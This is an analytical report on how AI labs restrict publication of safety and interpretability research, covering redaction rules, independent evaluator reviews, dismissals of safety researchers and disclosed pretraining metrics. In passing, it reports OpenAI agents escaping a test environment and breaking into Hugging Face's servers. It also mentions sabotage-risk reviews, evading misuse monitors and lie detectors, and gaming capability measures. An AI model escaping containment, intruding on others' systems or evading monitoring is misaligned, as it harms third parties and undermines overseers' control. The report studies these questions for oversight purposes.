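| Developer | Document or report | Grade of evidence | Stated or reported purpose | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One-sentence rule against publishing most capabilities research (2023) | Published rules | Avoid speeding up AI | Not covered; classed as alignment science |
| Anthropic | Formal review of difficult cases (2023) | Acknowledged procedure | Weigh safety benefit against faster capabilities | Covered in principle, since no research area is automatically safe to publish |
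| OpenAI | Charter (2018) | Published text, but a prediction and not a rule | Safety and security | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Review by policy, communications and legal staff, described to Transformer | Reported practice | Mostly to protect the company's image | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Policies on sensitive information (2026) | Acknowledged procedure | Not public | Not known |
| OpenAI | Terms for Apollo's reports (2026) | Published rules, for outside assessors only | Confidentiality, security and intellectual property | Not mentioned; Goodfire does the interpretability work under separate terms |
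| Google, before the merger | Papers wait until products can use them (2023) | Reported practice | Competitive advantage | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Updated publication policies (2025) | Acknowledged procedure | Preserve teams' ability to publish, according to the company | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Six-month embargo and tougher vetting (2025) | Reported practice | Competitive advantage | Not mentioned |
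| Google DeepMind | Harder approval of security papers, described by Carlini (2025) | Reported practice | Not given | Not mentioned |
| Meta | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Mistral | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |
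| xAI | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba | None found by December 2026 | None | None | None |

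## Telling safety-motivated secrecy from other secrecy

A lab that holds back an interpretability paper may be protecting the public, its business or its image. Outsiders can't tell which from the lab's explanation, because safety is the most respectable of these reasons and they haven't read the paper. But the motives lead to different decisions about some findings, and outsiders can look for those decisions.

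### Findings on which the motives disagree

Suppose, for illustration, that an interpretability team has written four papers.

| Paper | If the lab cares about safety | If it cares about business | If it cares about its image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| An impressive account of how its misuse monitor works | Withhold the details | Publish if it would attract customers | Publish |
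| Proof that its lie detector fails on its newest model | Publish, perhaps after a delay | Withhold if it would lose customers | Withhold |
| A harmless explanation that reveals how many layers the model has | Publish | Withhold | Publish |

If the lab withholds the cheaper training method, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether its motive was safety or money. Suppose an outsider initially considers the two motives equally likely, and that a safety review would block the paper 90% of the time and a business review 95%. Learning that the lab blocked the paper lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of a safety motive from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%.

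Withholding the paper on the misuse monitor is much stronger evidence of the lab's motive. If a safety review would block the paper 60% of the time and a business review 5%, learning that the lab withheld it raises the probability of a safety motive to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%.

Real companies have mixed motives, so it makes more sense to ask whether concern about harm ever changes a decision that the company would otherwise have made for business reasons. An outsider can check four things:

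1. Did the company state its criteria before the case came up? If it writes them afterwards, it can fit them to whatever it wanted to hide.
2. Does the rule ever stop the company from publishing something that would help it?
3. Can an independent person see what the company withheld?
4. Does the company count the items it withholds and publish the number?

The most convincing evidence that a company kept research secret for safety would be that it withheld a paper that would have made it look good or earned it money. Such evidence is the hardest to get, because a company that withholds a paper usually doesn't disclose what it gave up.

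### What SB 53 lets developers redact

California has turned parts of these checks into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*) covers companies that develop the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework every year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

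Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Section 22757.12(f) of the statute also allows redactions needed to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

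The act sets the criteria for redactions in advance, and readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. But any one of the grounds is enough, so a developer could remove a dangerous training method as a trade secret without having to consider whether it was dangerous. The act doesn't require an outside reviewer to check the redactions, although the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist if an investigator asks for it later.

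Like Anthropic's own rules on redacting its Risk Reports, the act doesn't cover research papers.

### Redactions that an outsider has checked

Independent review can add information about Anthropic's risk reports, which the company can redact on similar grounds. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five redacted passages (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety.

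METR thought the labels were mostly fair. But one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and METR would have preferred the safety label to also mention Anthropic's operational security. It judged that disclosing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one redaction. Someone who had read only the published version could not have made these corrections.

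A count of redactions can be misleading, however, because a company can get it down to zero by summarising its evidence instead of blacking it out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about AI doing AI research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

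METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its report, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

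The terms of the review let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to its summary of the redactions, which a website reposted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

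Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the material was commercially sensitive, and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR.

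Both reasons are plausible, but as with the cheaper training method, a company that cared only about money would have made the same choice. The redactions are therefore weak evidence of how much weight Anthropic gives to safety. A right to redact anything non-public also provides no criterion for choosing what to redact. Anthropic does much better on independent access, because METR saw the evidence and could tell readers how much was missing.

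### The talks over what evaluators may publish

This kind of check works only if labs let evaluators publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI called for "editorial independence". In October two people familiar with the private discussions told Reuters that both companies had been asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, and still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of them.

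Both companies reportedly feared, for commercial reasons, that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to a rival. One source said the proposed precautions included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

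A company needs a right to remove dangerous details from a report to stop them from getting out. A right to approve the whole report goes further, because the company could use it to block a conclusion that was merely embarrassing. By that standard, OpenAI's stated position was better than Anthropic's position on new evaluators. The terms OpenAI later agreed with Apollo don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.

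A lab with even a narrow right to remove confidential information can hide a lot. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap would often occur in interpretability work. For example, an evaluator explaining why a deception probe failed might have to describe the model's architecture.

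Evaluators also depend on the labs for access, and may soften a report without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

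OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An independent reader with that fear is still much better than none, but a lab should arrange for one who doesn't need to be invited back.

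### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

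OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed the breach of its policies, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it hasn't publicly explained what else the researchers did.

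The researchers give a different account in posts and a letter quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its AI agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang thought remaining staff would learn from the dismissals that they could be fired for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

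Outsiders can't tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may have good legal or ethical reasons not to describe what happened, but reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the company hasn't shown that it was preventing harm to the public, because its confidentiality policies may also protect trade secrets.

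It is also unclear whether staff could have known the rules in advance. OpenAI says the policies were clear. The researchers' letter asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could publish those rules and let an independent reviewer read the disputed messages and say publicly whether they contained dangerous information, commercial information or neither.

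An interpretability researcher who helps an outside auditor would face the same uncertainty. Suppose the auditor asks which internal signal a company's lie detector reads. The answer might help an attacker, but without it the auditor can't test the detector properly. If the researcher could be fired for guessing wrong, the safest choice for them is to say nothing.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

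Some of DeepMind's secrecy is easier to classify. The Washington Post reviewed a contract that bars a researcher at Google DeepMind in Britain from ever criticising the company, and interviewed two current employees about it. IBTimes UK reports that dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and that some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

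Two people who had resigned over Google's military work made the clause public on 21 October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC about it, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted the text from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch complained that it had no exemption for disclosures that whistleblowing law protects. British law voids any contract term to the extent that it prevents such a disclosure. To be protected, a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show something like a crime or a danger to health and safety.

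On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause restricting criticism by former employees. A few days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer include it. Google didn't say whether it would change existing contracts, as the employees wanted. One of them doubted that a court would uphold the clause but thought it would still intimidate people. Another argued that public warnings from staff are often the only way people learn about AI's harms, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

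The clause fails as a safety measure because it restricts opinions rather than dangerous information. A former employee who wrote that DeepMind's managers had ignored warnings would breach it without revealing any technical details, while one who praised Google and explained how to evade its misuse monitor would breach only other obligations. A lifetime term doesn't suit most hazards either, since a finding usually becomes less sensitive as others rediscover it. Google may have had ordinary legal reasons for using such a clause, but the clause protects the company's image.

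### What a count of published papers can't show

Because staff are so restricted, outsiders may judge the labs by what they publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and put each paper into a single category.

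Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers, of which 19, or 24%, were about mechanistic interpretability. Only work on improving human feedback was more common, at 39%. So the three companies were willing to publish some interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues considered the field relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some research on defending models from attack, which could help attackers. They wrote this before Goodfire trained a model with probes.

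The count doesn't show how many papers the companies held back. The 19 papers could have come from 20 drafts, with 95% released, or from 38 drafts, with 50% released. The 24% share doesn't show this either, because it also depends on how many papers the companies release in other fields. If they had blocked five of the ten papers on robustness, which is work on making models reliable with unusual inputs, interpretability's share would have risen to 19 out of 75, or 25%, with no additional interpretability papers.

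A drop in the number of published safety papers wouldn't show why labs were publishing less. Delaney and colleagues note that national security or the effort of writing a paper can also keep safety research unpublished. The count also depends on the method, and a fault in their code caused an earlier version to miss some relevant papers. The period they studied ended before the press reported DeepMind's embargo. A newer count could show whether output has changed since then, but it wouldn't show the reason for any change.

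The labs could fill this gap themselves by publishing counts of their review decisions. A company might report, for example, that its staff submitted 40 interpretability papers in a year, and that reviewers released 33, delayed four, refused two as dangerous and refused one for commercial reasons. These counts would reveal nothing about the findings. They would omit projects that researchers abandoned because they expected a refusal, so the company would also need to ask its staff about those, ideally in an anonymous survey.

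### The pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well its models had predicted text at the end of pretraining, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Pachocki reported that the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that average uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1.

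Pachocki wants labs to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The post acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. This is a rare case of a lab explaining why it released something that could hurt its business.

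On 4 December Anthropic published the equivalent curves for Claude, but mainly to argue that such a limit wouldn't work. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed out that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

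| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He preferred a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors and other checks.

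Both companies gave rivals information that they could have kept secret, which counts in their favour, but they also had something to gain. OpenAI's curve improved steeply in 2026, which may impress investors, and each company was promoting the kind of limit that it preferred. The figures were also not obviously harmless. Pachocki told every developer roughly which score had come with the breakthrough in mathematics, and predicted more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A competitor could treat those numbers as targets. The post discusses how informing competitors could disadvantage OpenAI, but not whether the figures might encourage them to go faster.

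Anthropic published its curves only a month after redacting METR's evidence. The two decisions are fairly consistent, because the curves show how good each model was, while the redacted evidence would have shown what was causing the speed-up. A lab could do the same with an interpretability tool such as a lie detector, publishing how often it fails but withholding the details that would help someone evade it.
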